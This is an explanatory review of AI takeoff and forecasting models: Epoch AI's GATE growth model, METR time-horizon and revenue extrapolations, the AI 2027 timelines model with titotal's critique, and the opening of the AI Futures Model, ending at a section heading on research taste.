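The planner can raise effective compute by buying chips, by paying for research into better chips, or by paying for research into better algorithms. Both kinds of research follow the semi-endogenous law, with annual research spending, I, as the measure of effort. For hardware efficiency, H, which is the FLOP per year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform, the law is

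growth rate of H = θ × I^λ × H^(−φ)

Software efficiency, S, follows the same equation with its own spending and its own values of θ, λ and φ. The default λ is 0.14 for both hardware and software, so doubling a research budget speeds up progress by only 10%. The default φ is about 0.08 for hardware and 0.32 for software. To keep up the same growth rate after efficiency doubles, research spending has to rise by 46% for hardware and almost fivefold for software. On Davidson's estimates, a 74% rise in effort would be enough for software. The difference is partly because *GATE* counts research in dollars and assumes that a 1% bigger budget buys only about 0.35% more research labour.

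Counting in dollars also changes the feedback loop. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI takes over research tasks and does them faster. GATE's research equations contain no labour, human or artificial, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which leaves more money for research.

Progress slows further as each technology approaches a ceiling. GATE multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. The default ceiling for software is 10,000 times the efficiency of 2025 (the paper's text says 100,000 in one place). By the time algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2025, the ceiling alone has halved their growth rate. Epoch AI calls the default ceiling highly speculative and lets users set it anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times the 2025 level.

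Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only the chips that people have yet to buy. The stock of effective compute, C, therefore changes each year by

C × (growth rate of S) − 0.3 × C + (new chips, in dollars) × H × S

The 0.3 represents the chips that fail or become obsolete each year, about 30% of the total. At the default starting values, software efficiency grows by 70% a year, so effective compute would grow by 40% a year even if nobody bought another chip. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called this distinction between hardware and software critical and said he had not seen it in an economic model before.

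GATE makes chips more expensive the faster the planner expands the stock, because chip factories take about two years to build and their suppliers can't easily expand. With the default settings, chips cost 34% more than their list price when the planner adds them at a rate of 10% of the existing stock per year, 3.75 times the list price at 50%, and ten times at 100%. GATE applies a milder version of the same penalty to ordinary capital.

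Because of heat, usable compute in GATE eventually levels off at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, roughly what the best possible conventional chips could do with 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. GATE starts at about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, about ten orders of magnitude lower, so this limit has no effect on the early years.

### From compute to automated tasks

Each year the planner splits effective compute between training and inference, which means running models that are already trained. Training compute accumulates into a single total, which GATE treats as the size of the largest training run. Inference can partly make up for a training run that is too small:

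capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

The multiplier is how many times its normal compute an AI system may use on a task. With m = 2, two OOMs of extra inference compute have the same effect as one OOM of extra training compute. In the example in *GATE*, the largest training run is 10³⁰ FLOP and the system may use 100 times its normal inference compute. The square root of 100 is 10, so the system can do whatever a 10³¹ FLOP training run would allow. The multiplier is limited to 100,000 by default, so extra inference can match a training run up to 316 times larger.

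This extra capability takes more compute to use. If a task calls for a training run ten times larger than any so far, AI can still do it, but each unit of work takes 100 times as much compute. The planner has to weigh one larger training run against years of compute-heavy inference. Golub wanted a clearer argument for this part of the model. Developers usually charge the most per word for their largest models, so a larger model would do a hard task more cheaply only if it needed far fewer steps.

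GATE then converts capability into the share of tasks AI can do. That share starts at 10% and stays there until capability reaches a threshold, then rises by the same amount with each OOM until AI can do everything. The default requirement for full automation is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, based on Bio Anchors. The default gap between the threshold and full automation is 55% of the distance between the largest run of early 2025, which Epoch AI took to be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and full automation. That is about 6 OOMs, so the share starts to rise at roughly 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP and grows by 15 percentage points with each further OOM.

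The inference multiplier supplies up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the 10³⁰·⁶ threshold, so the largest training run only has to reach about 10²⁸ FLOP, some 230 times its initial size, before AI can do more than the initial 10%. This partly explains why things happen so quickly in the default run.

Even when AI can do a task, compute limits how much of it AI can do. GATE counts *digital workers* by dividing the compute available for a task by the compute needed to match one human worker at it. This requirement ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. The higher figure is about 30 times the one Epoch AI uses for the human brain. The 10²⁸ FLOP a year available at the start would be enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

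### From automation to output and new investment

World output is a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and capital, with exponents of 0.65 and 0.35. (Users can add a fixed resource such as land, which is off by default.) Labour is a CES combination of all tasks, with ρ at −0.65, so the tasks that AI can't do limit how much the others add to output. In a task that AI can do, a digital worker is a perfect substitute for a human one.

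GATE's users choose between two extreme assumptions about workers displaced by AI. By default, displaced workers move immediately and without cost to the tasks that remain. In the alternative, each worker can do only one task and leaves the workforce for good when AI takes it over. If AI can do half of all tasks and digital workers are unlimited, the total labour input is 5.8 times what it would be without automation when everyone moves, and 2.9 times when nobody does. Reality must lie somewhere between these assumptions, but GATE has no setting for that. Even the harsher case, which covers workers like Kannegieter's trader who never finds another job, still shows a large gain from automation.

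In ordinary growth models, labour limits growth because nobody can invest in having more workers next year. In GATE, the planner can add digital workers by buying chips, and this is the main reason growth accelerates. Golub disliked calling this an accumulation of labour. He thought that algorithms and specialised machines were accumulating instead, and that a copy of a model that runs for a few minutes and shuts down isn't much like a worker. His complaint is mostly about vocabulary, since the chips do accumulate in GATE's equations. But it exposes a gap in GATE, which leaves out the cost of the robots and other equipment that digital workers would need for many jobs.

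All of this has to be solved together, because how much the planner should spend this year depends on what AI will be worth in every later year. The software starts with a guess at the choices for each of 160 years, repeatedly adjusts them to raise the total value of consumption, and reports the first 80 years. An Epoch AI researcher described the solver as "some clunky variant of gradient descent" in the organization's *How close is AI to taking my job*. The solver can fail to find the best plan, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result disappears.

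### The default run

According to the March 2025 post that launched *GATE*, the default planner immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI. Investment in computing alone may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the actual level at the time. Most of this money would otherwise have gone to conventional investment, and the planner commits it years before AI produces much of value.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They explain this figure by the value of full automation, which would let AI do all the work that the world now pays workers about $50 trillion a year to do. If full automation is ten years away and worth $50 trillion a year, getting it one year sooner is worth about $31 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. The planner would value it somewhat lower, because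 people will be richer by then. Investment that brings full automation forward by several years could therefore repay very large sums.

According to the launch post, growth soon rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of 3%, or about 6% to 60% a year, during a period of automation that lasts roughly a decade. Even with modest returns to research, the world in the model gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, when the share is between 50% and 70%.

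The task formula helps explain why growth rose so much so early, a result that surprised GATE's developers. Going from 10% to 30% automation with plentiful digital workers raises the labour input by a factor of 1.9. If that happens within three years, output grows by about 15% a year even without new machines or buildings. The growth rate depends on how fast automation spreads as well as how far it has spread, and the planner's spending makes it spread very fast.

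The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin opened their podcast episode on the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), with the claim that its default scenario has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho confirm the figure and call it "far too aggressive to be plausible". Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand, both before and after reading the paper. Benzell reasoned that there would be no time to build new machines by 2027, so AI would have to produce the growth by doing work that people can do remotely. If that is a quarter of all work, AI would have to take over practically all of it within two years.

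The 23% also depends on the planner investing $25 trillion in 2025. Nobody invested that much, so the default run diverged from reality in its first year, and its growth figure for 2027 can't be a forecast. Epoch AI describes all of GATE's results as conditional on their assumptions and says they don't represent its own predictions. That is reasonable, but it leaves users to decide which results would hold under more realistic spending.

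### What the add-ons change

Epoch AI built two optional add-ons to make the planner behave more like real investors.

The first add-on deals with spillovers from research. A company that finds a better algorithm can't keep all the benefits, because competitors copy it, so companies do less research than would be best for everyone. The add-on makes the planner underestimate how productive research spending is. With the setting at 10, the planner expects each dollar of research spending to achieve only what ten cents would. It makes a complete plan based on this mistaken belief and doesn't revise it, even when research turns out to work better than expected.

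The second add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. The planner starts with several possible curves relating compute to automated tasks, which are identical up to a point, after which all but one level off. Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will eventually do all of them. The two possibilities look the same until AI reaches 30%. Once AI passes 30%, the planner rules out the lower limit and invests with full confidence.

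Potlogea and Ho tried both with these settings. The research add-on alone barely changed investment in 2025, probably because it lowers the apparent return on research but not the return on buying chips. Adding uncertainty cut investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone was spending. They then assumed that displaced workers never find new jobs. With all three changes, growth was 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, comparable to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still passed 30% around the point of full automation.

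Potlogea and Ho take this as evidence that rapid growth is a robust result. It is robust to the frictions they tried, but the uncertainty add-on is more limited than its name suggests, because GATE requires the true curve to reach 100%. A user can represent investors who doubt full automation, but not a world in which full automation never happens. Benzell and Fradkin met the same restriction when they chose the most pessimistic settings the website allowed and still got world growth of 10% in 2030. Benzell thought that even someone who expects a takeoff should want a model in which it might not happen.

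### One planner in place of an industry

The planner knows the model's equations, never duplicates work, and cares about everyone. *GATE* offers it as a benchmark because companies acting separately in complete, competitive markets would reach much the same result, apart from the spillovers. But AI development isn't much like that, and the differences make the model overestimate investment in some ways and underestimate it in others.

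GATE's planner trains one frontier model, whereas in reality several companies each train their own. Benzell would divide the training compute by five to allow for five leading laboratories. That reduces it by 0.7 OOMs, which on the default settings lowers automation by about 11 percentage points at any given date once automation is spreading. He conceded that this might mean a delay of only a year, because training compute grows so quickly. Companies in a race may also overinvest, each hoping to win a monopoly. Fradkin guessed that underinvestment is the bigger problem, since a company that develops a technology useful to the whole economy captures little of its value.

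Golub argued that AI research may also produce harms that companies don't pay for, such as political instability or the loss of control over dangerous weapons. If those harms are large enough, the world may already be investing too much. He suggested adding taxes and subsidies on investment to the model, which would be easy and would let governments see how policy changes the projected path. GATE can be adjusted to represent some policies, such as a cap on training runs, but the planner's goal doesn't account for catastrophe.

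While GATE was in development, Benzell told Epoch AI that it would be better to let users set the saving rate directly. He argued that the planner's preferences mainly determine how much the world saves, and do so in a confusing way. In GATE, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, compared with about a third now. World saving would then depend on whether those owners save more or less than workers do, and on how much governments borrow. We can't learn either from GATE, because its single planner represents everyone.

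This criticism is about how GATE sets investment, which is what it was meant to improve. Davidson guessed when investors would recognize AI's potential, whereas GATE's planner recognizes it from the first day, and the resulting investment is further from what investors did than Davidson's guess was. Deriving spending from a goal makes the model more consistent, but the results are realistic only to the extent that somebody is pursuing that goal. Benzell's adjustable saving rate would give up some of that consistency and probably make the early years more believable.

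Potlogea and Ho are unsure why investors spend so much less than the planner would. They suggest fear of regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism. They also allow that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see, but they still think the result should make people somewhat more inclined to believe that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is weak evidence for that, because a model that overstates the value of AI would produce it too. Market prices could help separate the two explanations, since investors who expected the growth GATE projects should be driving up interest rates. But GATE doesn't calculate interest rates or wages, as Epoch AI acknowledges in the paper.

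### Tasks that never change, and technology that never improves

GATE uses one value of ρ for every pair of tasks. Benzell pointed out that this requires a view on how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus, and he didn't know how anyone would estimate that. He thought most pairs of tasks substitute for each other fairly well but the minority that don't would hold back the economy, so he recommended a much lower ρ than the average pair would justify. At the lowest setting, −5, automating half of all tasks with unlimited digital workers multiplies the labour input by 2.3, compared with 5.8 at the default.

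Potlogea and Ho reply that growth usually still surges within the first five years even when the bottlenecks are much stricter. Their reply addresses how strong the bottlenecks are, but not how long they last. In GATE, enough compute removes every bottleneck, including those in nursing and mining. A task that stayed unautomated because of the law, or because customers wanted a person to do it, would keep limiting output however cheap everything else became.

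GATE also fixes the list of tasks. In the past, people whose work was automated often moved to kinds of work that hadn't existed before, and some economists expect this to continue. Golub adds that the relationship between people and AI will change during the period GATE covers. An AI that does routine work makes an experienced employee more valuable, but a better AI might supervise that employee or take over the job. He thinks letting ρ change over time could significantly alter the model's predictions.

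GATE combines all tasks into a single product, which people can consume or invest. But people want haircuts and housing as well as software, and they won't accept ten times more software in place of a home. If AI makes some goods nearly free, people spend most of their income on the goods it can't make cheaper, and overall growth comes to depend on those. Economists call this a Baumol effect. GATE includes the effect among tasks but not among the things people buy. *GATE* notes that adding it there could make the bottlenecks more severe, and for a sceptical economist this may be the model's most serious omission.

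Other omissions make GATE's growth projections too low. It holds total factor productivity constant, so the economy never gets better at turning labour and capital into output. In the model, AI replaces every worker but never invents a medicine or a more efficient engine. Fradkin gave the example of a warehouse that becomes more productive by using AI to decide when to run its heating, without replacing anyone. GATE does not model such gains. Epoch AI left out productivity growth partly because, with many plausible settings, it would make growth accelerate without limit and consumption become infinite, leaving the planner with no best plan.

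Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is overconfident to put the chance that growth above 30% a year is possible this century below 1% or above 99%. GATE is reasonable evidence against going below 1%, because a fairly ordinary growth model produces explosive growth once labour becomes something people can build. It is weaker evidence against going above 99%, because the model excludes worlds in which full automation never happens.

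GATE also rules out the fastest takeoff scenarios. Some AI researchers think AI could improve its own software by several orders of magnitude within a year while the rest of the economy barely changed. In GATE, economic output funds software research, so an improvement that large would require the world economy to grow by more than 1,000% in a year.

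## How far does extending a trend line get?

The simplest forecasts extend a measured trend at its recent growth rate to find when it will reach a chosen target. This requires a current value, a doubling time and a target, but no theory of what drives the growth. Applied to METR's time horizons, the method predicts that AI will succeed at half of year-long software tasks by about 2028 if the recent trend continues, or about 2030 if growth follows a slower trend. The arithmetic is easy to check, but nobody knows how long a time horizon would be enough to automate AI research.

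### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times to get each task's length. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies a logistic curve in the logarithm of length, which one can write as

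probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours and its 50% horizon is 12 hours.

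The horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long agents take, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Many short tasks don't add up to a long one, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always solved a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

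METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR enlarged its task suite, the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reported a much faster rate for recent models. Dror Poleg charts METR's fitted results and gives figures for the whole series and for models since 2023.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole series, first estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
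| Whole series, later fit | 188 days | 3.8 times |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 7 times |
| Recent models, enlarged suite | About 3.5 months | About 10 times |

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, after correcting its calculations that March. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had expected this problem because longer tasks cost much more to build and to test on people. He worried that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027.

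METR instead added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 and published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, horizons grew by 1.7 doublings in the seven months after Opus 4.6, or one doubling every four months. This shows no slowdown, but it is a weak check because the report is second-hand and the task suite had changed.

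### From a horizon to a date

The calculation is

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, it takes 3.8 doublings to reach a working month and 7.4 to reach a working year. If each doubling takes four months, reaching a working year takes about 30 months.

| Target at 50% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
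|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 3.8 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One work-year | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten work-years | 10.7 | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2032 |
| A hundred work-years | 14.0 | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2034 |

Making the target horizon ten times longer adds 13 months on the faster trend and 23 months on the slower one. Kokotajlo isn't sure whether automating coding would take a one-month horizon at 80% success or a hundred-year horizon. Those targets are ten doublings apart, so the choice between them moves the date by more than three years even on the faster trend, compared with only two years for the effect of the choice of doubling time on the date of reaching a work-year horizon.

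The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. Reaching a work-year from there takes nine doublings, which would last until early 2029 at four months per doubling. The same calculation can't be done for 99% reliability, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure that horizon.

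### The same method with revenue

One can also extend the trend in AI companies' revenue until it matches the world economy. The AI Futures Project put the leading companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's current annual output. At that rate, this would take six years, until around the end of 2031.

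Halving the target to $50 trillion brings the date forward by only six months. The date depends much more on the growth rate. Revenue would reach $100 trillion in 2033 if it only tripled each year, and in 2038 if it doubled. Every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off. The AI Futures Project thinks AI might be an exception because it could in principle do any kind of work, but this argument assumes much of what the forecast is supposed to show.

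Revenue is also an indirect measure of capability. It can rise because more customers adopt existing systems, and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AI that can do everything. Extending the revenue trend gives a date close to those from time horizons, but this agreement isn't strong confirmation, because both trends partly reflect the same few years of rapidly rising investment.

### What could bend the line

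METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It also saw no sign of levelling off. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so a good fit to past data can't rule out a later slowdown.

Progress could slow because the inputs to AI development, such as chips, energy and investment, can't keep growing at recent rates forever. Kokotajlo thinks the faster trend since 2024 may be temporary, caused by companies scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that earn a reward. Companies could scale it up quickly while it used a small share of training compute, but not once it used most of that compute. In December 2025 he therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate.

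AI's help with research could make the trend steeper. METR examined internal data at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check these figures. If the estimate is right, recent horizons already include some of this effect, and a forecaster who adds a speed-up to the recent trend may count part of the effect twice.

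### Benchmark tasks and real work

Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In the November update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful.

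OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and draw METR's curve through them, the 50% horizon rises from just under an hour to about two hours and twenty minutes. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend.

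On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 17. This estimate is rough because it extends the curves to tasks much shorter than the ones used to draw them. But it is close to the 16 minutes Naam finds in OpenAI's data after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google is nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

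Part of this difference comes from how people measure task length. METR's testers start with no knowledge of a project, so they may need up to ten times longer than an expert who works on it every day. Naam finds that the gap at 80% success is widening. If so, no fixed delay will correct the forecast. A constant 33-fold gap could be corrected by adding 20 months, the time the faster trend takes to double five times. The 50% trend is the better guide when people can easily spot and discard failures, while the 80% trend matters more when an unnoticed mistake would do serious harm.

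### The AI 2027 model's corrections

The AI Futures Project tried to account for some of these complications in the timelines model it published with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model forecasts when a leading company will have a *superhuman coder*, meaning AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends METR's trend.

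That version starts with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, each chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need, ten years for Lifland and six weeks for Jurkovic. In about 45% of simulations, growth is *superexponential*, or faster than exponential, because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.6. Most of the other simulations keep the doubling time constant, and about 10% lengthen it.

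The model then adds AI's help with research. Lifland assumed that AI was already making algorithmic research 1.1 times faster and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times faster, with the multiplier rising as AI approaches that milestone. The simulation runs one day at a time. In the model, half of progress comes from compute, which AI doesn't speed up, so a day when algorithmic research runs at three times its normal speed counts as two days of progress. Because the multiplier rises over time, even simulations with a constant underlying doubling time become superexponential in calendar time.

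With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027. A computational physicist who writes as titotal then published a long critique of the model, and the authors replied in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then infinitely many doublings take a finite time:

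4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Without any help from AI in research, the curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Unlimited | Never | 45 months |

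Lifland's requirement is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's, but on the superexponential curve it adds only eight months. The choice of target, which is the main source of uncertainty in a simple extrapolation, therefore has little effect on the forecast date. The starting horizon hardly matters either. If the 2025 model had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still reach ten years in 45 months, eight months later than it does from 15 minutes.

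The authors replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the initial doubling time. They think how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker AI would also start with a much longer doubling time. This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but it means the forecast depends mainly on the initial doubling time and the 10% reduction. The model originally used exactly 10% in every superexponential simulation, without allowing for uncertainty in that figure.

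Lifland gives two arguments for superexponential growth. First, if AI eventually beats people at coding tasks of every length, it should succeed at least 80% of the time however long the task, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to steepen at some point. Second, he thinks very long tasks draw on a common set of skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that learns to handle one-year projects should find two-year projects only slightly harder.

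titotal doubted that long tasks would become easier in this way, partly because there are fewer examples of them to learn from. By the time the horizon reaches ten years, the curve has it doubling every 25 days. Compute and training data hardly change in that time, and the model counts AI's contribution to research separately, so it is unclear what would improve the AI so quickly.

The argument from infinite horizons gives good reason to expect the trend to steepen eventually, if AI comes to surpass people at tasks of every length. The model assumes in these simulations that the steepening begins at a horizon of 15 minutes, which the argument doesn't show. Lifland's intuition is that the steepening becomes substantial only when horizons reach weeks or months, and he concedes that the formula is too aggressive for shorter ones. He still thinks the original model should have given superexponential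 growth more than 45% of the weight.

### The fit to the past

Running a model of steady trends backwards can also test whether it reproduces earlier years. titotal found that the AI 2027 model did this badly. It put AI's research multiplier in 2022 at about 0.6, which would mean AI slowed research down. Its superexponential curve also fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly.

The authors traced much of the problem to a bug in how the multiplier grew. The code raised the whole multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 at a constant percentage rate, which made it about 3.1 at the halfway point and less than 1 in the past. A more sensible rule would apply this growth only to the part above 1, which is AI's contribution. The multiplier would then be 1.9 at the halfway point and never fall below 1. Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later.

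The superexponential curve fitted the past much better after the correction, while the exponential one fitted worse. The authors admit that this was luck, since they hadn't tested the fit before publication. They also argue that, with so few measurements, forecasters shouldn't rely too much on such tests, especially for the earliest models, which METR tested on a different kind of task.

titotal made a similar point about the future by drawing six curves that all arguably fitted the data. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, or never. The authors agreed with this part of the critique. It weakens the case for any particular curve, including the plain exponential, whose main advantage is that it needs fewer assumptions.

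The model's second version was supposed to start from a forecast of when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then add time for the remaining differences between those tasks and real work. But titotal found that the simulations did not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. They used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. The forecasters accepted that they had combined the parts of this version badly.

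### What the corrections did to the forecast

The authors paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding mistakes. After all the fixes, including a few the authors made on their own, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors consider revisions of this size normal in a young field, and they point out that a 30% chance still deserves serious preparation. But the corrections nearly doubled the median time from publication to a superhuman coder, from 28 months to 55.

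titotal offered no alternative forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The authors replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who decides to attend law school without considering AI is in effect betting that it won't disrupt the profession soon, so they think a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. That is a good reason to publish such a model, though it doesn't justify much confidence in its dates.

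The AI Futures Model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor. While building it, the AI Futures Project found a further mistake in the old model, which assumed that software progress never gets harder. Under that assumption, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE avoid this mistake by using a semi-endogenous law.

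## What does the AI Futures Model add between today's coding tools and superintelligence?

The AI Futures Model follows a leading AI company as AI takes over its coding, then its choice of experiments, and finally all of its research. It keeps the feedback loop of the earlier models, measures capability in effective compute, and uses a semi-endogenous law for software progress. Its main addition is *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Coding and taste improve separately in the model, and the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence depends mostly on taste.

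The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what an AI could do if someone dropped it into the world of today.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Match the output of all the company's coders working without AI, using 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also show as much research taste as a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher, using 1% of the compute |
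| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Lead the company's best researcher by twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and automate 95% of remote jobs in the US after three months' preparation |
| Superintelligence | Do those jobs with a lead over the best human twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

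The AI Futures Model converts research ability into the general abilities in the last two rows only very roughly. In 2026 its developers rephrased the first milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A reader objected that no company will face that choice, so people could disagree about whether AI had reached the milestone. The developers accepted the objection but said the alternatives they had considered seemed worse.

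### A requirement taken from a benchmark

The AI Futures Project bases the training requirement on METR's time horizons instead of on the brain. It estimates how horizons lengthen as effective compute grows, then calculates how much effective compute it would take to reach the length required for an Automated Coder.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold each year and horizons double every four months. Each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute then brings three doublings. If an Automated Coder needs nine more doublings, it needs three more OOMs, which take three years at the current pace. They take six years if a chip shortage halves the growth in OOMs, and less than three if AI speeds up the research. A trend line drawn against the calendar gives three years in every case. At the AI Futures Model's median settings, each doubling of the horizon also takes fewer OOMs of effective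 compute than the one before.

This approach lets forecasters revise the requirement whenever METR tests a new model, which they couldn't do with the brain anchors. But the horizon an Automated Coder needs is still a guess, and so is the shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with a plain exponential in December 2025, his date for an Automated Coder became five years later, 2034. A shorter doubling time of about four months brought it forward again to 2030. Kwa, in his note for METR, warns that the parameter for how the curve steepens can move the date to anywhere from 2028 to 2049.

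Kokotajlo also worries about how METR measures horizons. As he understands it, METR's longer tasks had more skilled human testers than its shorter ones. METR's curve-fitting can also give a model a shorter horizon after it improves at some of the tasks. He guesses that neither problem matters much in practice. As a rule of thumb, Kokotajlo and his coauthors expect a trend to last about as long as it already has. That supports extending the horizon trend for a few years, but not into the 2050s, which some of their simulations reach.

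### From automated coding to faster experiments

As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. AI also becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do. The total work on each task is

work = human labour + AI efficiency × compute assigned to the task

The company divides its coders and its compute for AI coding among the tasks to maximize output. A CES function with ρ = −2 then combines the tasks. Because this ρ is lower than the −0.5 in the Full Takeoff Model, the tasks AI can't do limit the total more.

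Adding coders helps less than making each coder faster, because people working in parallel have to coordinate. By default, the model therefore takes the square root of coding labour, so that a hundredfold increase counts as a tenfold increase in speed. Another CES function, with a median ρ of about −0.15, combines this square root with experiment compute raised to the power 0.65. The result is experiment throughput, the rate at which the company can run experiments. The illustration in the table assumes that compute and labour have equal weight, experiment compute stays fixed, and AI can do unlimited work on the tasks it has automated.

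| Coding tasks automated | Coding labour | Square root | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited | About 100 times |

At 99% automation the company gets a thousand times as much coding done, but its experiments go only 4.5 times faster because they are still limited by chips. Ten times more compute for experiments would double throughput without any extra coding. The ceiling in the last row depends heavily on the weights and on ρ, and nobody knows the right values. The AI Futures Model gives a 90% interval of 2 to about 200 times for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research.

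If the true figure is near 2, automating coding does little for the rest of the research. These estimates are based on how human researchers would use more labour or compute, but AIs doing the research might find ways to run the same experiments on fewer chips. Progress towards an Automated Coder can also stall if the company's chip supply grows more slowly or the last coding tasks prove much harder than the rest.

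### Automating research taste

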